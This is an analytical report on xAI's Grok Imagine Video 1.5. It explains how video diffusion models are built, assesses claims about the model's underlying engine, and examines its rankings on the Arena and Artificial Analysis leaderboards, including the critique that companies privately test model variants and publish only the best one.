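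The next step is compression. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million pixels, too many for the main model to process one by one. Developers first train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that turns a picture into a much smaller code and back again. It might reduce a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 768 colour values, to 16 or 48 numbers. Neighbouring frames are mostly alike, so a VAE for video can also compress across time. In one example from the interview, each code covers 8 by 8 pixels over four frames. Ordinary video files such as MP4s are also compressed, but Ethan He said that format is extremely hard for models to learn from.

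The main model then learns to generate these codes by diffusion, which means starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In flow matching, a common variant that he mentioned, the developer mixes each number x in a clean code with a random number ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the code is clean, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. During training, the model receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the clean code x to the noise ε. If x is 4, ε is −2 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 1 and the correct prediction is −6. Subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture gives 1 − 0.5 × (−6) = 4, the clean value.

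When the model makes a new video, there is no clean version to recover, and many videos could fit the same noise. The model's first prediction is roughly an average of them, so using it as the final result would produce a blur. Instead, the model takes a small step toward that prediction, predicts again from the slightly cleaner code, and repeats. The VAE then turns the finished code into frames. To animate a still image, a developer can also compress the image and supply its code without noise, so that the model fits the other frames to it. xAI has not said whether version 1.5 works this way.

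Developers usually train an image model first and build the video model from it. Images take far less computation to process than videos, so the model can learn what words refer to from a billion captioned images. Ethan He said that 10 million videos alone might not contain enough language for the model to learn to interpret users' requests.

A trained model follows its prompt too literally, because its training captions described everything in view. Given only "a cat", it may show a motionless cat on a white background. Many services therefore have a language model expand the user's prompt first. In Cosmos, the language model was larger than the video model, which had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Ethan He recalled that a "happy sheep" looked computer-generated without rewriting and beautiful with it.

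The last stage is to make the model fast enough to sell. By his estimate, a flow-matching model needs about 100 denoising steps per video, and some diffusion models need 1,000. In step distillation, developers train a second model to reach the same result in a few steps. He thinks this works because the second model only has to imitate the first, whose behaviour is much simpler than the whole internet. Developers often add a judge network that classifies videos as generated or real, so the second model learns to produce a convincing video rather than match a particular one. Cosmos ran in four or eight steps. Going from 100 steps to eight removes 92% of the denoising work but doesn't shorten prompt rewriting or video decoding.

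### What Ethan He said about Grok Imagine itself

Ethan He said much less about xAI's own system. When he arrived in mid-2025, the company had no video data, no video infrastructure and no video model. A few engineers built version 0.9 in three months. He attributed the speed to frequent experiments, and said that fixing small bugs in the data and training software often improves a model more than new algorithms do.

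Version 0.9 generated audio and video jointly, he said, which fits xAI's later statement that version 1.5 makes both in one pass. Joint generation is difficult because the timing has to be exact. A caption can say that a man slams a door without saying when, but the bang has to come at the moment the door shuts. Sound is also harder to caption, since most models that describe video cannot process audio, and language models are poor at describing the beat and tone of music. The team needed both human and AI-written descriptions, detailed enough for a deaf person to work out how the music sounds.

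He believed version 0.9 was the first such model in large-scale use. This is doubtful, because Google's Veo 3 was generating video with synchronised sound in May 2025, months before version 0.9 came out.

He also worked on two later features, video extension and reference images. Many creators make longer videos by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. After a few rounds the picture deteriorates, and the model no longer has information about what a character sounded like or what was in the room earlier. Grok Imagine's extension feature instead gives the model context from the whole preceding video. The computation needed grows quickly, since five seconds of video came to 50,000 or 60,000 tokens (the units a model processes) in Cosmos, and 50 seconds would come to at least 500,000. Reference images are a substitute that needs less computation, because the user supplies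 a character's picture only for the shots where that character appears.

xAI still offered extension only on version 1.0 in November, so this part of the interview doesn't describe what API customers get with version 1.5. For them, making a fresh still for each shot, as xAI recommends, should at least stop the picture from deteriorating further with every clip.

When one of the hosts remarked on how fast Grok's image generator was, Ethan He credited distillation, the absence of long "thinking" before each image, and xAI's engineering work to run the models efficiently. That is the closest he came to confirming that xAI uses distillation, and he was talking about images. xAI has not said whether version 1.5 Fast is a distilled copy of version 1.5.

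### How far to trust the interview

Latent Space introduced Ethan He as the person who led Grok Imagine. Guodong Zhang, the xAI co-founder who headed the Imagine team until March 2026, disputed that and credited others with most of the work and with version 1.5. Zhang was in a better position to know who did what, although he has a stake in how people remember the project. In the recording, Ethan He claimed less than his hosts did, describing himself as one of a few engineers on version 0.9 and the leader of a small group that later worked on long, interactive video.

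The dispute has little bearing on the technical explanation, because an engineer can know how people train video models without running a project, and he was open about what he could not discuss. A bigger limitation is that he did not describe version 1.5. xAI could have replaced the VAE, the main model or the whole design between October 2025 and May 2026, and nobody could tell from this interview.

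His broadest claim needs more caution. He argued that recent gains in video come mostly from language models, which rewrite prompts and plan scenes, rather than from the video models themselves. He had just left video work to concentrate on language models, which gave him a reason to see it that way. One host called it an extreme view and said that developers still need both. The claim also seems to fit image-to-video less well than text-to-video. A language model can add a background to the prompt "a cat", but a user's photograph already includes the background. What remains is mostly motion, which the video model has to get right.

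### Text-to-video in two stages

xAI's clearest statement about the design of version 1.5 came on July 31, when it wrote that text-to-video "pairs our image generation with image-to-video". In other words, the image generator makes a still and version 1.5 animates it.

xAI's text-to-video runs two models one after the other each time a customer asks for a clip. When a developer instead trains an image model first, the result is a single video model that has learned from images.

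The still limits what the second model, version 1.5, can do. If the image generator misspells a shop sign or gives a violinist two bows, version 1.5 receives the mistake as its first frame and is supposed to keep it. The still also has to show the right moment. For "a vase falls off a shelf and shatters", the clip should start with the vase on the shelf, but an image generator may well draw it in pieces because that is the most striking part of the prompt.

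Users can avoid some of this by running the stages separately. Suppose 80% of stills are good, and 50% of animations made from good stills are good. The automatic route then succeeds 40% of the time, so at $1.40 for 10 seconds at 720p, a good clip costs $3.50 on average, excluding any charge for the still. A user who picks a good still first spends about $0.05 on images at $0.04 each and $2.82 on two animations, or $2.87 in total. The percentages are invented, but choosing the still first saves money whenever bad stills are common.

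Because of this pairing, votes on image-to-video clips reflect version 1.5 alone, while votes on its text-to-video clips also reflect the image generator. A better image generator could raise the text-to-video score without any change to the video model. xAI may already have upgraded the image generator in its apps. On September 5, Grok's account on X announced that the Imagine Video 1.5 agent, which plans and assembles longer videos, was now powered by the new Image 2.0 model. Basenor took this to mean that version 1.5 had a new underlying engine, but more likely Image 2.0 makes the still images and version 1.5 continues to animate them.

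### The Aurora claim

Many articles state that version 1.5 runs on an "Aurora autoregressive engine", and some add that xAI trained it on 110,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI. But xAI introduced Aurora as an image generator. Its *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), published 18 months before version 1.5, describes Aurora as an autoregressive network trained "to predict the next token from interleaved text and image data". The post doesn't cover video or sound, or give a number of GPUs.

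An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time, as a chatbot writes a sentence. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each depending on everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A diffusion model refines all parts of the clip together. At the Cosmos rate, a purely autoregressive model would make at least 50,000 predictions in a row for a five-second video. A distilled diffusion model would make four or eight passes, though each pass covers the whole clip and so takes far more computation than predicting one token. The diffusion model can also adjust the opening of the clip until the last step, whereas the autoregressive model has to continue from what it has already produced. An autoregressive model can, however, keep adding to a video. As the investment firm Activant Capital explains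 in a report that also repeats the Aurora claim, diffusion needs much more computation as clips get longer.

Autoregression and diffusion can be combined. A model can generate a video in ten-second sections, each depending on the last, and use diffusion within each section. Or a language model can plan an image token by token and pass the plan to a diffusion component that draws the image. So a confirmed report that version 1.5 was "autoregressive" would still leave much of the design unknown.

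The earliest dated source for the full claim appears to be ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Guide*, a reseller's blog post from June 2, the day before xAI announced the preview. It lists the engine as "xAI Aurora autoregressive, trained on 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs". Two other ImagineArt pages suggest how the name spread. *xAI Grok Imagine* applies the 2024 description of Aurora to the Grok Imagine image generator and gives its release date as December 2024. *xAI Grok Video* also calls an earlier Grok video model "Aurora".

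Other sites changed the details. On June 5, Basenor described Aurora as predicting tokens across "interleaved text, image, video, and audio", which is close to xAI's 2024 wording but adds video and audio. It said the training took place at Colossus 2, xAI's data centre complex, with about 555,000 GPUs, and that the system also used technology from Hotshot, the startup xAI bought in March 2025. The Hotshot claim fits poorly with Ethan He's recollection that xAI had no video model a few months after the purchase. Build Fast with AI called the engine "Aurora-2".

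The claim first appeared in the news on June 17, when Peter Zhang (2026) repeated it without citing a source in *xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Sets Benchmark in AI Video*. Zhang also gives an "unchanged" price of $0.06 per second, but xAI did not charge that price for either version 1.0 or version 1.5.

The GPU figures probably describe data centres and not the training of this model. Basenor gives 555,000 as the total for Colossus 2, and xAI had no obvious need for even 110,000 to train the model. Ethan He mentioned video models with about 20 billion active parameters and said Cosmos trained on tens of trillions of visual tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model of that size trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, 110,000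 of them would finish in about nine hours. Long videos need extra computing, which might extend that to a day or two. xAI could have used more computing if it trained a much larger model or ran many experiments.

No first-hand source supports the claim that version 1.5 is built on Aurora. When a Latent Space host suggested that Grok's image model was not autoregressive, Ethan He said he could not comment. The indirect evidence slightly favours diffusion for video, because he called xAI's process standard, described diffusion as the standard method and named distillation as a reason for the image generator's speed. The image generator that makes the stills for text-to-video could still have been developed from Aurora, whatever method version 1.5 uses to animate them.

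## Public votes on the Arena leaderboard

Version 1.5 entered Arena's image-to-video table in first place at the end of May 2026. By December 1 it was 11th of 51 models. It fell mostly because newer models entered the table above it, but its own score also dropped by 20 points.

### How Arena collects votes

Visitors to Arena's website log in, upload an image, write a prompt and vote on the two anonymous clips they get back, as Arena explained when it brought video voting from the chat service Discord to the web. Arena then reveals which models made the clips. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

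On Discord, other members could also see the clips and vote on them. Arena noted in March that since the move to the web, only the person who wrote the prompt votes. That person knows what the prompt was meant to produce and, if the picture shows a friend, can tell when the face stops looking right.

Arena has no fixed set of test images. The two models in a single vote get the same picture and prompt, but across all votes, version 1.5 has animated different pictures from its rivals. Those differences should mostly even out over tens of thousands of votes. The resulting average still depends on the pictures Arena's visitors choose to upload, which may not resemble an advertiser's product shots.

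Arena voters apparently hear the clips' sound, which probably helps models that generate audio. Arena ranks all image-to-video models in one table, with or without audio, but it lists Google's Veo 3 twice. On December 1, the entry with audio was 23rd and the entry without it was 33rd. The faster Veo 3 Fast was 24th with audio and 34th without. Some of version 1.5's score may therefore come from its native audio, but the table doesn't show how much.

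### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena calls its scoring method the Bradley-Terry system. The method uses the Elo win formula and fits scores to all the votes at once, so a model's score can change when its opponents gain or lose votes against other models. Arena first removes duplicate votes, votes where something revealed a model's identity, and votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns.

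Arena tags a score "preliminary" when it has tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the tag once the model has collected enough new votes after release. A low vote total doesn't fully explain the tag, although Agentpedia (2026), a site for developers that copied several of Arena's video tables in June, describes it as a sign of too few votes. In its June 23 copy, version 1.5 was still preliminary with 44,400 votes, while many older models with fewer than 10,000 were not.

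The tag also implies that Arena's visitors were judging version 1.5 under a codename before they saw it on the table.

### The debut at 1,473

Arena announced on X that the preview had taken first place, 52 points above version 1.0 and ahead of Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse. The site traeai, which publishes AI summaries of posts, reproduces the announcement. The review site aibestat reports that the preview scored 1,473, from a little over 5,500 votes.

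By the Elo formula, a 52-point lead means that voters should prefer version 1.5 to version 1.0 about 57% of the time:

1/(1 + 10^(-52/400)) = 0.574

That is a clear improvement, but a modest one for twice the price at 720p.

The lead over Seedance 2.0 was probably within the margin of error. On the June 23 table, Seedance had a margin of ±10 points, and another new model with about the same number of votes had ±11. If the two errors are roughly independent, the margin on the difference is √(11² + 10²), or about 15 points. Seedance had 1,454 points earlier in the spring, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, and 1,474 by June 23. If it was still at 1,454 when version 1.5 arrived, the lead was 19 points, just outside that margin. If its score had already risen, there was hardly any lead. aibestat described version 1.5 as only "narrowly ahead", which suggests that Seedance's score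 had already risen.

xAI had been first on this table before, by even less. Version 1.0 led on February 10 with 1,402 points to 1,401 for a Google model, in Arena's table from that day. Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each score, the range of positions that the margins of error allow, and for version 1.0 it ran from first to fourth.

### From first to 11th

Three weeks after its debut, version 1.5 ranked third, effectively tied with Seedance 2.0 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash. By December, the top rankings had changed substantially.

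| Date in 2026 | Version 1.5 | Its rank | Seedance 2.0 | HappyHorse 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of May | 1,473 | 1st | Below 1,473 | Below 1,473 |
| June 23 | 1,466 ±5 | 3rd of 42 | 1,474 ±10 | 1,444 ±10 |
| December 1 | 1,453 | 11th of 51 | 1,479 | 1,443 |

The ten models above it in December are mostly newcomers. This table combines the scores on Arena's December table with the dates in its changelog:

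| Rank | Model | Score | Joined the image-to-video table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,510 | After October 26 |
| 2 | Kling 4.0 | 1,498 | November or later |
| 3 | MiniMax H3 | 1,495 | August 3 |
| 4 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,495 | August 17 |
| 5 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,488 | August 27 |
| 6 | Wan 3.0 | 1,483 | September 2 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,479 | Before version 1.5 |
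| 8 | SkyReels V4 | 1,477 | Probably after June 23 |
| 9 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,466 | By June 23 |
| 10 | HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 | 1,457 | September 30 |

The changelog has no entry for SkyReels V4, but it probably joined later, because a model with 1,477 points would have led the June table. Gemini Omni Flash had only 5,373 votes on June 23 and almost certainly joined after version 1.5's debut. Seedance 2.0 is therefore the only one of the ten that version 1.5 had to beat in May.

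New models explain nearly all of version 1.5's fall in rank. If it had kept its 1,473 points, it would still have been ninth in December, because eight models scored higher. If its score had fallen to 1,453 but no new models had arrived, it would have been second, behind Seedance 2.0 and 10 points ahead of HappyHorse.

The first 7 points of the score's fall, from 1,473 to 1,466, could easily be chance. A model that enters the leaderboard at the top is more likely than most to have been lucky in its first few thousand votes, and later votes then lower its score.

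The next 13-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, since the margin of error in June was only ±5 points. A shift in Arena's whole scale doesn't explain it either, because version 1.5 also fell relative to models that were on the leaderboard throughout. Its lead over HappyHorse shrank from 22 points in June to 10 in December, and it went from 8 points behind Seedance 2.0 to 26 behind. Its lead over version 1.0 fell from 52 points at the debut to 43.

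Something besides chance variation in the votes probably changed after June. Visitors may have started uploading different kinds of pictures, or the new models may beat version 1.5 more often than a single rating scale predicts. xAI could also have changed the model, since the December table lists it without "preview" in its name. Arena's public figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

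Version 1.5's 11th place in December was approximate. HiDream was 4 points above it and FLUX 3 Video was 2 points below, so a few thousand more votes could reorder all three. Its 57-point gap to the leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, was more certain. A gap of that size predicts that voters prefer Gemini about 58% of the time. The gap is slightly larger than the improvement from version 1.0 to version 1.5.

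All these votes are for version 1.5 at 720p, and xAI now sells 1080p as well. Resolution seems to affect how people vote on Arena. Version 1.0 has separate entries for 480p and 720p, and in March the 720p entry was 23 points higher. A 1080p entry for version 1.5 might rank higher, although both Seedance models ahead of it were also entered at 720p.

### Text-to-video and editing

Version 1.5 could not appear on Arena's text-to-video table in June because it still required an image with every prompt. Version 1.0 ranked 10th of 41 on June 10, with 1,358 points from 131,624 votes. Gemini Omni Flash led with 1,527.

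On September 5, Arena added "grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent" to the text-to-video table. The changelog gives no score or rank for it. Any rank there would be weak evidence about the video model, because votes for the agent also depend on its planning and on xAI's image generator.

Arena's changelog has no video-editing entry for version 1.5 up to late October, which fits xAI's documentation, where editing is listed only for version 1.0. Version 1.0 ranked fourth of seven in video editing on June 29, with 1,264 points. Runway's Aleph was last with 1,194.

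Given the 70-point gap between those two scores, voters should prefer version 1.0's edits to Aleph's 60% of the time. xAI reported in January that its own raters did so 64.1% of the time. The two results are about as close as could be expected, since the prompts and judges were different.

### The ratings of 1,404 and 1,330

Two wrong ratings for version 1.5 have circulated since June. One is "1404 ±6", which both Basenor and King of Computer Media's *Beats Seedance 2.0! xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Tops Global Rankings* (2026) reported as its debut rating on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. This is an old Arena score for version 1.0. On Arena's March 6 table, almost three months before version 1.5 appeared, xAI's best entry had the same rating, from 66,616 votes.

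A score of 1,404 is also inconsistent with the model taking first place from Seedance 2.0, which already had 1,454 points. Someone probably combined the 52-point gain in Arena's new post with an outdated copy of the table.

WinBuzzer's *AI VIdeo* gives version 1.5 a score of "around 1,330" on the "Image-to-Video Arena" but doesn't name a source. None of the dated Arena scores for version 1.5 is close to that. The figure most likely comes from Artificial Analysis's separate table for clips without sound, where version 1.5 had about 1,328 points in August, according to invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026). It can't come from the firm's table for clips with sound, where Artificial Analysis listed 1,111 points that month. The connection to the table without sound is still a guess, since WinBuzzer was reporting on the June release and would have seen an earlier score.

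invideo made a mistake of its own with these numbers. It described version 1.5 as falling from about 1,473 in June to about 1,328 in August, and presented this as a lesson in how quickly rankings change. But the first score is from Arena and the second is from Artificial Analysis. A real drop of 145 points would mean that a rival that used to tie with version 1.5 now beat it 70% of the time. On Arena, it lost 20 points in six months.

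### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns its original leaderboard, which ranks chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of a model on Arena and made only the best one public. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

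Testing several variants and publishing only the highest-scoring one can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests 10 equally good variants, and each measured score has a standard error of 6 points, about what 5,500 votes would give. Some variants will score too high by chance and others too low. On average, the highest of the 10 scores will be about 9 points above that variant's true level (1.54 × 6). If the company publishes that score and withdraws the other variants, readers won't know that it was the highest of 10.

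Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributes its data. Companies receive prompts and votes for their own models and can use them to train the next one. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all the data, and OpenAI 20.4%. Models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta had the highest peak rates of appearance on Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% in one experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of test prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

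Their last major complaint was that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but had officially listed only 47 as retired. When models drop out, old and new ones share fewer opponents, which makes comparisons between their scores less reliable.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Other authors were at universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

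### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of the claims of unfairness. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine variants in early 2025, two to three times as many as labs like xAI and OpenAI had tested, which would mean roughly three to five for xAI.

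Arena also said that the benefit of private testing is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. It said the gains of 100 points or more came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of random variation. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a better result there doesn't establish a better result with human voters.

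Part of the dispute was about definitions. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of its leaderboard, compared with the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. But the published paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models with only their weights released (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena's argument about size is convincing for the chatbot table, where the leading models collect votes quickly and early luck soon has little effect on their scores. Its argument about disclosure is weaker. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant, but Arena still publishes a codenamed model's score only if the company releases the model. Arena did promise that if a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the company's scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes. It introduced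 the "preliminary" tag in September 2025, with no minimum number of variants required for the tag to apply.

Arena has a commercial interest here too, since it earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### How far the criticism applies to video

The argument about private testing applies to version 1.5. Arena invites video voters to discover models "under a codename" before release, and it appears to have tested this one that way. If xAI tried several variants and chose the best, the debut score was probably a few points too high, which would have been enough to decide first place in May. There is no public evidence that xAI did this, and a single variant with lucky early votes would have produced the same pattern of scores.

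By June 23, though, version 1.5 had eight times as many votes as at its debut, most of them cast after xAI had chosen which model to release. Private selection can't have had much effect on its position after that.

Arena's video votes are also very unevenly distributed, and xAI got the largest share in early 2026. Between the February 10 and March 6 tables, the image-to-video total grew by 124,355 votes. Version 1.0 at 720p gained 52,948, so it took part in about 43% of the new comparisons. Google's model, which was one point behind it in February, gained 807. Of the 33 models on the February table, 24 gained almost none, so Arena had evidently stopped showing them to voters but kept their scores on the page.

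Extra votes make a score more precise, which is why version 1.0 had a margin of ±6 in March and Google's model had ±12. They don't raise the score by themselves, but they could help xAI indirectly, because Arena shares some of its feedback with developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*. In the months before it released version 1.5, xAI may have learned more than its rivals about what Arena's voters like. Whether it used that information in training is unknown.

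The training result is the least applicable to video. Singh and colleagues tested text models on text prompts, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with video. Training could have a similar effect there, for instance if voters reliably favour bright colours or dramatic camera moves and a developer trains for those. But a video model also has to keep a visitor's photograph intact while animating it, and a developer can't prepare for photographs that visitors haven't uploaded yet.

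A broader objection applies to both kinds of leaderboard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which cites Singh and colleagues, argues that preference votes measure how well outputs appeal to typical users with typical requests, not how a model performs in long, consequential work. Visitors to the video leaderboard judge one pair of clips at a time, so their votes don't test whether a character stays consistent from shot to shot, as a film-maker needs.

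A model with a high average score can also be weak at one kind of shot. Agentpedia describes a test by a creator called Alpha Mom, who gave four models the same bridge-jump stunt and ranked version 1.5 last, behind Seedance 2.0, Gemini Omni Flash and Kling 3.0. Arena's voters at the time ranked version 1.5 well above Kling 3.0. One person's test with one prompt doesn't refute the result of 44,400 votes, but someone planning a stunt scene might reasonably give that test more weight than the overall rank.

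## Votes by screened evaluators at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis has never clearly ranked version 1.5 first, although Arena did at launch. In the firm's ranking for image-to-video with sound, the model was fourth in late August and ninth on October 26. Articles from June that listed it as first on Artificial Analysis probably confused the two sites.

### How the firm collects votes

Arena's visitors vote on clips made from their own pictures. Artificial Analysis chooses both the voters and the pictures. Under its rules as of early December, it screens every evaluator in advance and supplies 1,000 starting images with matching prompts for the board with sound, and 500 for the silent board. One comparison works like this:

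1. The firm picks a use case, such as advertising, and a capability, such as lip sync, and draws a prompt at random from that combination.
2. The evaluator sees the starting image, the prompt and two anonymous clips of up to 10 seconds, along with short hints about what to look for.
3. The evaluator switches between the clips in a single player and can vote only after each has played for at least eight seconds.

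On the leaderboard with sound, the firm asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the audio too. It also evens out the volume so that no model wins by being louder.

Keeping the starting image on screen should help evaluators notice when a face has changed. The hints are more debatable because they direct attention to what the firm considers important, which may not be what ordinary viewers care about. The prompts are also deliberately hard, with large movements and several interacting subjects, so a model that excels at gently animating portraits gets little credit for it.

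For text-to-video, about one in five comparisons is a check with an agreed answer, and Artificial Analysis discards every vote from a session that fails. Its image-to-video rules mention the screening but not these checks.

Evaluators never compare clips with sound to silent ones, and each board has its own ratings. The firm sets the scale by fixing one model at 1,000 points and rating the others relative to it.

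The firm acknowledges that its confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation treats every vote as independent. An evaluator who dislikes one model's colours may vote against it 50 times, which is weaker evidence than 50 people voting against it once. Even a small correlation between one person's votes matters when each person votes many times. In a hypothetical case where every evaluator casts 50 votes and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.02, the interval should be √(1 + 49 × 0.02), or about 1.4, times as wide, so a margin of ±17 points becomes ±24.

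### Fourth in August, ninth in October

On August 24, Artificial Analysis ranked version 1.5 fourth, with 1,111 points (±8) from 5,840 votes. Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191. Another copy of the table from that day lists the two models at 1,110 and 1,192. Google's Gemini Omni Flash was third with 1,182, about 70 points ahead of version 1.5, which was only five points ahead of fifth place.

By October 26, version 1.5 was ninth with an Elo score of 1,067 ±17 from 3,463 votes, and MiniMax H3 led with 1,140. The gap to the leader had narrowed from 80 points in August to 73. By the Elo formula, evaluators should have preferred the leader in 61% of comparisons with version 1.5 in August and 60% in October.

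The model fell five places but stayed about as far behind the leader as in August. Six models that were not on the August table had entered above it: Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, Wan 3.0, FLUX 3, FLUX 3 Max and MiniMax H3 Max. The drop was five places rather than six because the earlier Gemini Omni Flash, third in August, was no longer listed. No model ranked below it in August had moved above it.

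The firm changed its reference model between August and October, so the fall from 1,111 to 1,067 does not mean that evaluators liked version 1.5 less. The reference model, whose score is set at 1,000, was Seedance 1.5 Pro in August and Kling 3.0 Pro in October. Kling 3.0 Pro had scored 1,072 in August, so converting August scores to the October scale subtracts 72 points from each. Version 1.5's August score would be 1,039 on that scale.

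A change of reference model doesn't affect the gaps between models, which makes them safer to compare:

| Compared with | Version 1.5 on August 24 | Version 1.5 on October 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | 80 behind | 54 behind |
| MiniMax H3 | 73 behind | 73 behind |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 5 ahead | 6 ahead |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 27 ahead | 25 ahead |
| Veo 3.1 | 27 ahead | 39 ahead |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 39 ahead | 67 ahead |

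Even these gaps call for some caution, because the October ratings evidently come from a different set of votes. Seedance 2.0 had 15,007 votes in August and only 2,799 in October. The August table lists "user votes" as the source of its ratings, whereas Artificial Analysis says the October table uses only private evaluators for clips with sound, so it is unclear how far the screening applied in August.

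The clips had probably changed too. The firm listed version 1.5 at its 720p price in August and its 1080p price in October. It also said 1080p was coming to the silent board, which implies that the board with sound already had it. MiniMax H3's 768p entry was new in October, so the model's two identical gaps may be partly a coincidence.

The gap at the top narrowed by seven points, which is too little to count as progress. But it is reassuring that version 1.5 held roughly the same position relative to most older rivals after so much had changed.

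The margin of error doubled between the two tables. The smaller number of votes alone would have widened it only to about ±10. Much of the remaining increase may come from a new statistical method that the firm introduced on its video-editing boards in October, which adds the uncertainty in every other model's rating. The firm still gave version 1.5 a narrow range of possible ranks, ninth or tenth.

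By early December the firm had moved to a new board with new prompts, which could change the gaps again. MiniMax H3 led Lightricks' LTX-2.5 Fast by 141 points in August. On the new board it led by 221, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a table limited to models that anyone can download. Version 1.5 is not publicly downloadable, so the table has no rating for it.

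### What sound does to the ranking

In August, version 1.5 was also fourth on the silent board, with 1,328 points. It was much closer to the top three there than on the board with sound:

| Compared with | Version 1.5 with sound | Version 1.5 without sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | 80 behind | 9 behind |
| MiniMax H3 | 73 behind | 18 behind |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 71 behind | 37 behind |
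| Version 1.0 | 35 ahead | 3 ahead |

From these figures, sound seems to account for much of the gap between version 1.5 and the best models. On silent clips, version 1.5 and Seedance 2.0 were nearly tied, with an expected vote split of 51 to 49. With sound, Seedance's expected share was 61%.

Sound also seems to have improved the most between versions 1.0 and 1.5. The newer model leads by 35 points on the board with sound but by only 3 on the silent board, which suggests that voters have almost no preference for its picture. This is surprising for a model that costs twice as much at 720p, and Arena's voters saw a larger improvement. The two boards have separate votes and scales, though, so comparing these leads may exaggerate the difference.

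Version 1.0 had a similar problem with text-to-video. In mid-June it ranked fourth on the silent table and 11th on the one with sound. It had 1,078 points with sound, while the two leaders each had 1,211, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Version 1.5 was not on that table because it could not yet make a video from text alone.

### Whether version 1.5 ever came first

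King of Computer Media reported on June 5 that version 1.5 had reached first place at Artificial Analysis, 52 points above version 1.0. Arena had announced the same 52-point lead for its own ranking. The article also includes a May 31 post by the film-maker JSFILMZ, who wrote that "Arena AI" had the preview in first place. This suggests that the article was describing Arena's ranking, not Artificial Analysis's.

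xAI's earlier success may have added to the confusion. Version 1.0 did enter the firm's rankings in first place for both text-to-video and image-to-video, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. By April 6 it had slipped to third for image-to-video, behind Seedance 2.0 and PixVerse V6, in a table from Magic Hour (2026), a vendor of AI video tools.

Version 1.5 almost certainly never led the leaderboard for video with sound. Seedance 2.0 already had 1,182 points there in the spring, so version 1.5 would have needed a June score about 70 points above its August score to lead. Chance in early voting rarely produces an error that large. A brief lead on the leaderboard for silent video is more plausible, since version 1.5 was only nine points behind Seedance 2.0 there in August, but the June articles contain no evidence of one.

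The preview did reportedly lead another ranking, Design Arena. On June 8, Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* (2026) relayed a post from Grok's account on X that put it first for image-to-video, with an Elo score of 1,357. Design Arena comes from Arcada Labs, a startup that had a team of three when it joined the investor Y Combinator's programme in 2025. Its founders wanted a standard for "taste, usability, or aesthetics" in AI-generated design, and their pitch in Y Combinator's *Design Arena* was mainly about badly designed user interfaces. The result agrees with Arena's from the same period, but it adds only a little support because it reached the press through xAI's own chatbot account, without a vote count or margin of error.

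### Where the two groups of voters agree

The closest tables to compare are the October one from Artificial Analysis and Arena's from December 1. Eight of Arena's top 15 models are also on the firm's table, and the two groups of voters put them in almost the same order. This table has each model's lead over version 1.5, in points:

| Model | Screened evaluators, October 26 | Public voters, December 1 |
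| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax H3 | +73 | +42 |
| Seedance 2.5 | +71 | +42 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | +65 | +35 |
| Wan 3.0 | +60 | +30 |
| Seedance 2.0 | +54 | +26 |
| FLUX 3 | +19 | −2 |
| Version 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | −25 | −10 |

The two sites rank only FLUX 3 and version 1.5 in a different order, and Arena's two-point gap between them is too small to mean much. Because the sites choose their voters and pictures so differently, their similar rankings are good evidence that version 1.5 was behind the top five models in the table by autumn.

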